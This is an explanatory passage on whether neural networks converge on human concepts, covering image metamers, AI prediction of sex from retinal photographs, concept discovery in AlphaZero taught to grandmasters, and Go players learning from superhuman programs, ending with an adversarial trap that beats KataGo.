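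This finding is evidence against the idea that networks share a way of seeing that is foreign to humans, but also against a strong version of convergence. Two networks might have nearly identical tables of similarities for a thousand photographs, yet one might classify a patch of noise as a dog while the other detects no object in it. The alignment scores in the earlier experiments could not have revealed this difference, because they used only natural inputs. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it concerns the events that produce real data, and the world doesn't produce these patches of noise. That is a fair defence, but it limits the hypothesis to the small part of all possible images that cameras record.

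People might also have individual invariances. Nobody can generate metamers for a person, because that would require complete access to the brain's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduce these invariances in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. This doesn't establish that people lack them.

The metamers may not be representative, because a network may treat a huge number of images as equivalent to one photograph and Feather and colleagues' method finds only some of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reproduces their result with 12 networks as observers, then compares the metamers with images found by a search that doesn't use gradients. Other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised late-stage metamers from standard networks, even though the images were further from the original photographs.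 Standard networks therefore seem to have invariances that other networks share, as well as ones peculiar to each network. It's harder to tell which kind is more common, because the search may have favoured natural-looking images, which would also be easier to recognise.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generates metamers from several networks at once, which offers a way to separate invariances the networks share from those specific to one network. Such an image can differ from the original photograph only in ways that don't affect any of the networks' representations. If people couldn't recognise it, the networks would share an invariance that humans lack.

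### A patient's sex in the retina

Networks ignore differences between metamers that are obvious to people, but they can also detect differences that people overlook. The best-known example involves photographs of the retina, which eye doctors use to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin and colleagues trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and identified sex with an AUC of 0.97.

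An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 means that, given one randomly chosen photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network would correctly pick the man's 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ophthalmologists had not known that men's and women's photographs differed in this way.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in a letter that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later studies confirmed that networks can detect sex from retinal photographs, but with varying accuracy. Korot and colleagues, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs*, trained a model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 252 photographs from elsewhere. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model's AUC on UK Biobank was 0.93, and its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent there to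 78.6 per cent on the outside photographs. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUC of 0.80 for a mixed clinical population.

The figures may be lower because the networks had partly relied on shortcuts. If one clinic treated more men and used a different camera, for example, a network could learn to recognise the camera. A disease that is more common in one sex could also serve as a shortcut. But the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the networks used shortcuts, because disease can also hide the real signal. On the outside photographs, Korot and colleagues' model was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision.

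The problem of shortcuts is at least as serious for race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reports that AI can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. Race is partly a social category and can affect where people live and which hospital they attend. The signal has to persist among patients imaged with the same equipment, and among patients with similar builds and illnesses, to count as something in the body that radiologists overlook.

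Researchers have only partly worked out what the retinal networks detect. Poplin and colleagues used attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the output. When the network predicted sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 per cent of samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) considered such evidence inconclusive. A map can show that the optic disc matters, but not whether the network uses its size, shape or colour.

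In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita and colleagues measured features that doctors already had names for and combined them in a statistical model, which told the sexes apart with 77.9 per cent accuracy. (A later paper, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, reports this figure as an AUC instead of an accuracy.) Women's retinas reflected more green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Networks may not use these features. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

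The networks may not all use the same features, since different studies point to the optic disc, the blood vessels and the fovea. A simple test of whether separately trained networks have converged on a distinction that people do not make would be to check whether they misclassify the same eyes.

### Teaching people the cue

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to turn a network's ability into knowledge that people could use. They trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's using 3,306 photographs, far fewer than the roughly 1.8 million that Poplin and colleagues had used. They excluded diseased eyes so that the network couldn't rely on sex differences in disease. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. A second network, trained with the sexes randomly relabelled, did no better than chance.

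The researchers then looked at attention maps and photographs that they had altered so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions had more vessel-like structures and a more prominent optic disc. The researchers used these observations to form 14 hypotheses, such as that men's optic discs are larger, and tested each by measuring real photographs. Nine held up on a first set of 100 photographs, and five of those held up on a new set of 400. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

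The second set was a valuable check on the first. The difference between the sexes in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the first set to 0.27 in the second, and the difference in optic disc size, which had seemed large, was no longer significant.

To test whether people could learn these features, Delavari and colleagues recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before judging another 100 pairs without feedback.

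| Group | Before training | Practice with feedback | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups improved from chance to about 66 per cent. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage before or after training. Delavari and colleagues compare this to determining the sex of day-old chicks, which takes professionals years to learn. In an earlier experiment, novices learned it quickly once someone told them what to look for, so finding the right feature may be harder than learning to use it.

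The AUC measures how often a network would pick the man's photograph from a pair, so it can be compared directly with people's accuracy at the same task. After training, people did about as well as the network that had inspired the features (66 to 73 per cent) but far worse than Poplin and colleagues' network (97 per cent). Delavari and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from their network. Ipek Oruç, who supervised the study, takes the remaining errors as a sign that further differences remain to be found, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's article *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024).

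However, people and the network may rely on different information even though their scores are equal. The verified differences are almost too small to explain the participants' success. In the set of 400 photographs, the largest was 0.3 standard deviations, in the number of branching points. Someone who counted these perfectly and always chose the photograph with more of them would be right about 58 per cent of the time, if the counts are normally distributed. Combining all five features would give about 65 per cent, even if they were unrelated and people judged each one perfectly. Actual accuracy would probably be lower, because vessels with more branches also have more branching points and nobody can count them all at a glance.

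Participants may therefore have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the pairs in the test may have differed more than the 400 photographs did. The study had no group that received feedback without the presentation, so it can't separate the effect of the described features from the effect of practice. It also didn't test whether the network uses these features. Researchers could test this by altering only the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's output changes.

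*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* later trained a network to identify sex from retinal images of patients with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels. The network did at least as well as earlier ones trained on small datasets, despite using fewer training images, possibly because the disease affects men's and women's eyes differently. Such a difference would be more useful to doctors than the original discovery, since they rarely need a retinal image to determine a patient's sex.

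## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The researchers who taught people to tell men's retinas from women's knew in advance what their network could detect and only had to find out how. Researchers at DeepMind attempted the harder task of finding concepts to teach without knowing what to look for. They used AlphaZero, the company's chess program, which became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. AlphaZero never trained on human games, so it can't have copied the concepts it shares with people. It is also a promising place to look for concepts that people lack, because players have studied chess for centuries and recorded much of what they know.

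AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. During training, the network learns to predict the moves the search settles on and the results of AlphaZero's games against itself.

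### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network represents concepts that human players use. They wrote each concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while others score the safety of the king or the mobility of the pieces. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose formulas encode human knowledge. The researchers added 116 of their own.

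For each concept they trained a linear probe on the activations z at one layer:

predicted value = w · z + b

Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, and a penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero. The concept increases in the direction of w, so w is a concept vector. McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

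A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing, because some concepts are easy to calculate from the board and a large random network may preserve enough information to recover others. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. For many concepts, these probes predicted poorly. Probes trained on AlphaZero's activations often predicted poorly for about the first 32,000 of its million training steps and then improved rapidly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten of its 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

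Probes don't show whether a network uses the information they find. To learn which concepts matter to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from the concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the best-fitting weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. The number of pieces and the control of space began to matter first, after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after 32,000 steps. A Stockfish score called imbalance contributed almost nothing to the prediction, although a probe could recover it from the early layers.

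Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He described a similar order of learning: the version from 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces, the one from 32,000 had mostly corrected this, and later versions improved mainly at attacking and defending the king.

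This agreement is better evidence of convergence between people and machines than comparing image models with people, because training on human data can't explain it. The shared task still could. People and machines play by the same rules with the same aim, and a queen can reach far more squares than a pawn, so any learner that plays well probably has to represent the difference. The agreement therefore supports the argument that few representations work well for demanding tasks, but it gives less reason to expect agreement in domains where people and machines have different aims.

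### Where the agreement stops

For some concepts, the resemblance to human knowledge grew and then shrank. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, became harder to predict from the late layers after about 100,000 training steps.

AlphaZero may have moved away from the human concepts, or it may have developed better versions of them that Stockfish's fixed formulas describe less well. The probes' largest errors support the second explanation in at least one case. McGrath and colleagues found that in all 12 extreme errors where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's network seems to take the coming capture into account, whereas Stockfish leaves exchanges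 to its search. Their scores can therefore differ even if both programs assign a queen the same value.

McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activations down into recurring patterns without using a predefined list of concepts. They could interpret some of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. Any concepts that AlphaZero represents and people don't could be among the unexplained patterns.

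Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different move preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies on the third move that many experts now consider equally good. AlphaZero was trained four times from different random starts. Two runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, and the other two gave 86 to 89 per cent to the other. All four runs used the same design, rules and training method, so sharing these doesn't guarantee the same preference when neither move is clearly better.

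AlphaZero's opening moves also developed differently from those of humans. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually became more selective. In the earliest recorded human games, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other moves became popular over the centuries. Measured by entropy, or how evenly the choices are spread, AlphaZero went from the equivalent of 20 equally likely moves to about seven, while humans went from 1.3 to 3.7. McGrath and colleagues warn that the records are not equivalent, because the human games come from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

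### Unfamiliar starting positions

A probe may detect a concept only in the kinds of position that the network has seen often. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Chess960, a variant that starts with the pieces on each player's back row shuffled. The rules of movement and most strategic principles stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. The network tested, a transformer with 270 million parameters that picks moves without search, plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops closer to amateur level at Chess960.

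They chose six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). They trained three kinds of probe on standard positions, then tested them on other standard positions and on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled by concept. The most accurate kind correctly classified 77 to 86 per cent of standard positions, depending on the concept, and 71 to 77 per cent of Chess960 positions.

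Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Their own results show a smaller loss, of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across the three kinds of probe and six concepts.

Another problem with the conclusion is that the probe is itself a trained model and could be what fails to generalise. If knights in the standard positions usually had their outposts on the same few squares, a probe could learn those squares and miss an outpost elsewhere, even if the network represented both in the same way. Training new probes on Chess960 positions would normally settle this. The researchers tried this and the new probes were no better overall, but each had at most 40 examples of its concept and at least 1,024 activations as inputs. With so few examples, a probe could fail to find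 a concept that the network represents well.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent by the fifteenth of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. A less dramatic reading is that late layers prepare a move, which does not require a full description of the board. Much of the accuracy in early layers may come from the input, which already includes information such as the position of a knight. Probing an untrained copy of the transformer, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, would show how much the trained network adds.

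### From rejected moves to a concept vector

Probes of this kind start from a list of human concepts, so they can only find the overlap between what people and machines represent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts outside that overlap in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first released as a preprint in 2023. They wanted a systematic way to find more examples like move 37, a famous surprise by the Go program AlphaGo.

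Their method uses AlphaZero's search as a substitute for human labels. In each position, the search explores many lines of play, prefers one and rates others as worse. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept motivates the choice, so the preferred line should contain more of that concept than a rejected line at every step. They look for the simplest vector v that satisfies this:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

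Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries at zero. In practice, the inequality needs a positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

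Suppose a layer had only three units and the lines were one move long. The preferred line gives activations of (2, 5, 1) and a rejected line gives (2, 3, 4). With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is (0, 0, −1/3), which uses only the third unit because it differs most. Suppose a second rejected line gives (2, 4, 1). The third unit has the same value in this line as in the preferred one, so it can't separate these two, and the smallest solution becomes (0, 1, 0). The extra comparison rules out a difference that happened to apply to only one pair of lines. For this reason, Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones, including lines that branch off a few moves later. The layers they used have 16,384 units each.

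The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so it would miss any that the network represents in a more complicated way. It also looks for only one concept per plan, although a plan may have several reasons behind it. Its advantage is that nobody has to name the concept first, and this has attracted interest from AI safety researchers. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relates the approach to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting an AI system's knowledge when people can't check the answers.

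### Choosing what to teach

A vector that separates good lines of play from bad ones may represent a concept every club player knows, or one that applies to only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore narrowed their search in stages.

The study began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61 per cent. Their choices probably differed because of something AlphaZero learned late in training, and so something fairly advanced.

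The next stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

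For the concepts with reported results, students improved much more after training on the prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students picked their moves without search, so they must have learned something about the positions that did not require calculating long lines. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have.

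However, students trained on the prototypes also outperformed students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions, so the benefit can't have come only from the concept each set was supposed to teach. The prototypes were apparently useful training material in general, perhaps because they came from positions on which two strong versions of the program differed.

In the last stage, Schut and colleagues tested for novelty by recording the network's activations on 17,184 positions and calculating their rank, the number of independent directions they occupy. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 23, part of the policy, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the researchers infer that the difference doesn't come simply from AlphaZero's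 positions being more varied.

By these figures, AlphaZero's games occupy at least 412 directions in layer 19 that the human games don't. The human games could also have directions of their own.

To score a single concept vector, the researchers approximated it using k directions from each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that passed the previous stage. The two filters together kept about 1.7 per cent of the candidates.

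### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one puzzle, White is to play on the ninth move of a game. Chess players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice because it brings a piece into play near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

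The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Black has in effect gained a move, but that move weakened the shelter its king is about to use. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White still has the better position, because its remaining pieces are well placed and Black's king is vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

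Strong players know that provoking a weakness can be useful and that a sacrifice can be worth more than the pieces given up. But it was unusual to provoke a weakness to prepare a sacrifice so early in the game, and to give up the queen for a lasting advantage instead of an immediate attack.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move, brings other pieces into position and eventually sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they accept that the common element may not be obvious. They also calculated how the concept relates to known ones and found links to control of space and to recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of when the concept occurs, though many chess plans involve space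 or recaptures.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. The players first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random.

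| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The rows add up to 13 of 52 puzzles solved (25 per cent) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. The preprint, which reported only percentages, gave the fourth grandmaster's second score as 44 per cent, or 7 of 16. The published gain of 6 percentage points also implies 7 of 16, so one of the published figures for this player is probably a mistake. Correcting it would make little difference to the total.

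All four players improved. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The standard error seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses that make a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, instead of the seven implied by the reported figures.

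This still suggests that the improvement was more than luck, but the evidence depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who contributed 5 of the 11 additional solutions. Without this player, the scores rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schut and colleagues say that the result is only a proof of concept and that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

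### What the grandmasters may have learned

Even if the improvement is real, the concepts may not have caused it. The researchers compared the student networks with others trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If that group had improved just as much, the benefit would have come from exposure to AlphaZero's style rather than from any particular concept.

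Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after a dozen puzzles in which the natural move is wrong, a player may simply become more suspicious of natural moves, an effect they call priming. They argue that players at this level already look for surprising moves and should be less susceptible than weaker players. But the players also learned from the puzzles what kind of surprise to expect. Once several solutions have been quiet moves on the other side of the board, an attacking capture that looks strong in an ordinary game looks less likely to be the answer.

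The scoring is another complication, because only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its choice is usually a good standard, but it may not be the only good move. It may also be a poor choice for a human player, who has to find all the follow-up moves in limited time. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that one grandmaster called AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 wrong in practice. A player could therefore score higher by learning to predict AlphaZero without getting better at chess. According to the preprint, a correct move with incorrect reasoning counted as wrong. This guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the scores depend partly on how the researchers judged the players' explanations.

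Another problem is that the concepts may not have been new to the players. The novelty filter compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games and doesn't directly test what people know. Grandmasters may understand a plan but rarely play it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate, and the filter would count that plan as new. The filter also can't detect human knowledge that AlphaZero's network doesn't represent.

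Another reason the filter may favour novelty is that Schut and colleagues found the concept vectors using positions from AlphaZero's games. Directions taken from those games might fit the vectors better than directions from human games, even if the concepts were ordinary. One could check this by finding concept vectors in one collection of human games and scoring them against a second collection from another period. If many of these vectors also passed as novel, the filter would be detecting differences between collections of games, not necessarily gaps in human knowledge.

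The low scores before training are better evidence on this point, though not conclusive. Some of the strongest players in the world missed three-quarters of the moves, and their comments included "something new" and "not natural". The misses show that the puzzles contained something the players couldn't readily apply, but a player can miss a move and still understand the concept behind it.

Fewer than one candidate in 40 passed the teachability filter, so we can't estimate from this study what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The rejected candidates probably included noise and familiar ideas, and perhaps some real concepts that the student networks couldn't learn from a few examples. People might learn some of those from a spoken explanation, or by playing out the alternatives against the program, which Schut and colleagues suggest trying.

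Other researchers can't repeat the full study with AlphaZero, because DeepMind has not released its code or games. It has also withheld the grandmasters' individual answers to protect their privacy. It did publish all the puzzles, so researchers could repeat the test on new players with a proper control group. They could also try the extraction method on Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues adapted the concept vectors to their transformer but used them to detect known human concepts, so their results don't confirm or contradict the discovery of new ones.

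### New concepts or new weights

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it connects concepts to positions. Human players learn what usually matters in each type of position, and these habits limit which plans they consider. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, it may be using concepts that people already know but weighting them differently.

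The difference is easiest to see in a simple formula for judging a position:

evaluation = w₁ · material + w₂ · king safety + w₃ · space + …

If AlphaZero only weighs familiar concepts differently, the numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃ change, and a grandmaster who already knows those concepts needs to adjust a few habits. A new concept adds another term, and no adjustment of the old terms will reproduce AlphaZero's judgement.

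McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's average values for the pieces are close to the human ones. This is compatible with a new weighting, because an average doesn't show how the values vary between positions. A program could value a queen at nine pawns on average across 100,000 ordinary positions and still give it up when the opposing king is exposed. In the bishop puzzle, the value of the sacrifice depends on a single pawn having moved one square, so the weights would have to vary with the position.

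Once the weights can vary between positions, a weighting is harder to distinguish from a concept. "Material matters less when the pawn is on h6" is a rule about weights, but if the same rule applied in hundreds of positions, players would probably name it and teach it as a concept. Many existing chess concepts may have started this way. For example, "compensation" means having enough activity or safety to make up for lost material, which is a judgement about how to weigh material against the other two.

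Schut and colleagues did not design their study to separate new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge from knowledge that people don't have. They call both "superhuman knowledge". They also define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps another learner with a task, which includes a useful new weighting of familiar ideas. These broad definitions are sensible if the aim is to improve human play, but they mean that the grandmasters' improvement wouldn't establish that AlphaZero divides up the game in a way that people don't, even if the study had a perfect control group.

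The evidence leans towards new weightings of known ideas, at least for the concepts that reached the grandmasters. The researchers could describe every published example in ordinary chess terms, and they say that each element of the concept in the bishop puzzle is already known. They point out that this is not decisive, because describing a concept in existing words makes it sound familiar, and a truly new one might need its own word. The filter for teachability may also have favoured recombinations of old ideas, because the students used in it already understood a great deal of chess.

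An experiment comparing AlphaZero's solutions with verbal advice could better separate the two possibilities. One group of strong players would study the solutions, as the grandmasters did. Another would receive only advice in existing terms, such as to give less weight to material and to consider moving pieces to the other side of the board. A control group would study unrelated solutions. If the advice helped as much as AlphaZero's solutions, the players would have needed only a new weighting. If AlphaZero's solutions helped more than both the advice and the unrelated solutions, there would be a stronger case that AlphaZero had taught the players something chess players don't yet have a word for.

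## Go: what players learned from machines and what the machines missed

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only a few dozen puzzles to learn from. Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs stronger than they are, and records of their games go back decades before those programs existed. However, the strongest Go programs fail at something that amateurs understand.

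### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones share six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

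Players therefore need to know which stones are connected and how many liberties they share. When two opposing groups surround each other, the one with more liberties usually wins the race to capture.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Traditional Go strategy strongly discouraged playing there at that stage, and professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. AlphaGo won the game. Lee had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

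Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of expert games and only then played against versions of itself. Its policy network could therefore estimate how likely a person was to play each move. For move 37, the estimate was one in ten thousand, according to a player quoted by Google Arts & Culture. The search that picks AlphaGo's moves takes this estimate into account but can overrule it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule that programs of this type use to decide which move to explore next:

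priority = V + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions found after the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 10,000 tries. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 then gets a bonus of 0.01, about the same as a move with a probability of 0.3 that the search has tried 3,000 times. So the search eventually tries even very unlikely moves, but keeps returning to them only if their value is high. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that move 37 must have had a very high value to make up for its low probability.

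This shows that AlphaGo's judgement of the position departed from human habit, but not that AlphaGo had a concept people lacked. The figure of one in ten thousand refers to how often people would play the move, not whether they could understand it. A single surprising move can also come from calculating the consequences in one position, whereas a concept should help in many positions and be teachable. And since AlphaGo had learned from human games, it may have combined familiar ideas in an unusual way. Its search also involves random sampling, so the same trained program might have played a different move if run again.

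### Seventy-one years of professional games

If superhuman programs have ideas worth learning, professional play should have improved after those programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have chosen:

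loss = chance after the program's move − chance after the player's move

If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 51.5 per cent, the loss is 3.5 percentage points. The researchers' Decision Quality Index is higher when the loss is smaller. They also measured novelty by checking whether a move had appeared at that point in any earlier game.

Human Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They played new moves more often, even though a growing record of past games should make it harder to play something new. These new moves also became associated with better decisions.

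Players may just have memorised the openings the programs played most often. This could raise both measures without any deeper learning, since a copied move can be new to professional play and would get a perfect score from the program it came from. Shin and colleagues therefore checked the moves that differed from the program's choice, and found that these had improved too. Memorisation could still explain this improvement, because a player may have memorised the program's second choice, which is often nearly as good, or may have reached an easier position by copying earlier moves.

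An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), compares the period after AlphaGo, when players could study only the moves it had played, with the period after a later program gave them access to its analysis. Play improved in the later period, which suggests that players learned from seeing why a move was good and weren't just copying. However, a program that analyses any position also supplies far more moves to memorise than AlphaGo's few published games did, so the improvement could also have come from memorisation.

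Positions that seldom repeat would be a better test, because memory helps little in them. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) introduces a measure called tension that could help find them. The paper uses KataGo, a strong open-source program, to predict who will own each point on the board, then makes small changes to the position and records how the predictions change. It uses these changes to build a network of the position and calculate tension. The measure stayed stable when KataGo searched ten times as much, so it does not seem to depend on a particular search setting. If professionals now lose less in complicated fights than their predecessors did, memorised openings are unlikely to be the cause.

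None of these studies has a control group of professionals who never used the programs, and all of them use a program to judge how well people play. Together, the studies make it likely that players learned something from machines. Like the chess study, they don't establish whether what players learned was a new concept or a new weighting of old ones.

### A trap that beginners can see

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game early. After the researchers blocked this trick and trained the adversary again, it found a way to capture a large group of KataGo's stones.

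The trap works in three steps:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones now form a closed loop.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the loop from outside.
3. It fills the loop's remaining liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo can easily save the loop until late in this process, but it typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game. Often it recognises the danger only one move before the capture. Searching more positions before each move helps only a little:

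| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Researchers took five positions from games it had lost, each at its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five even when it searched a billion positions.

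The adversary beats KataGo only by exploiting this one weakness, and is otherwise a poor Go player. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the trap without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trap against KataGo and several other leading programs.

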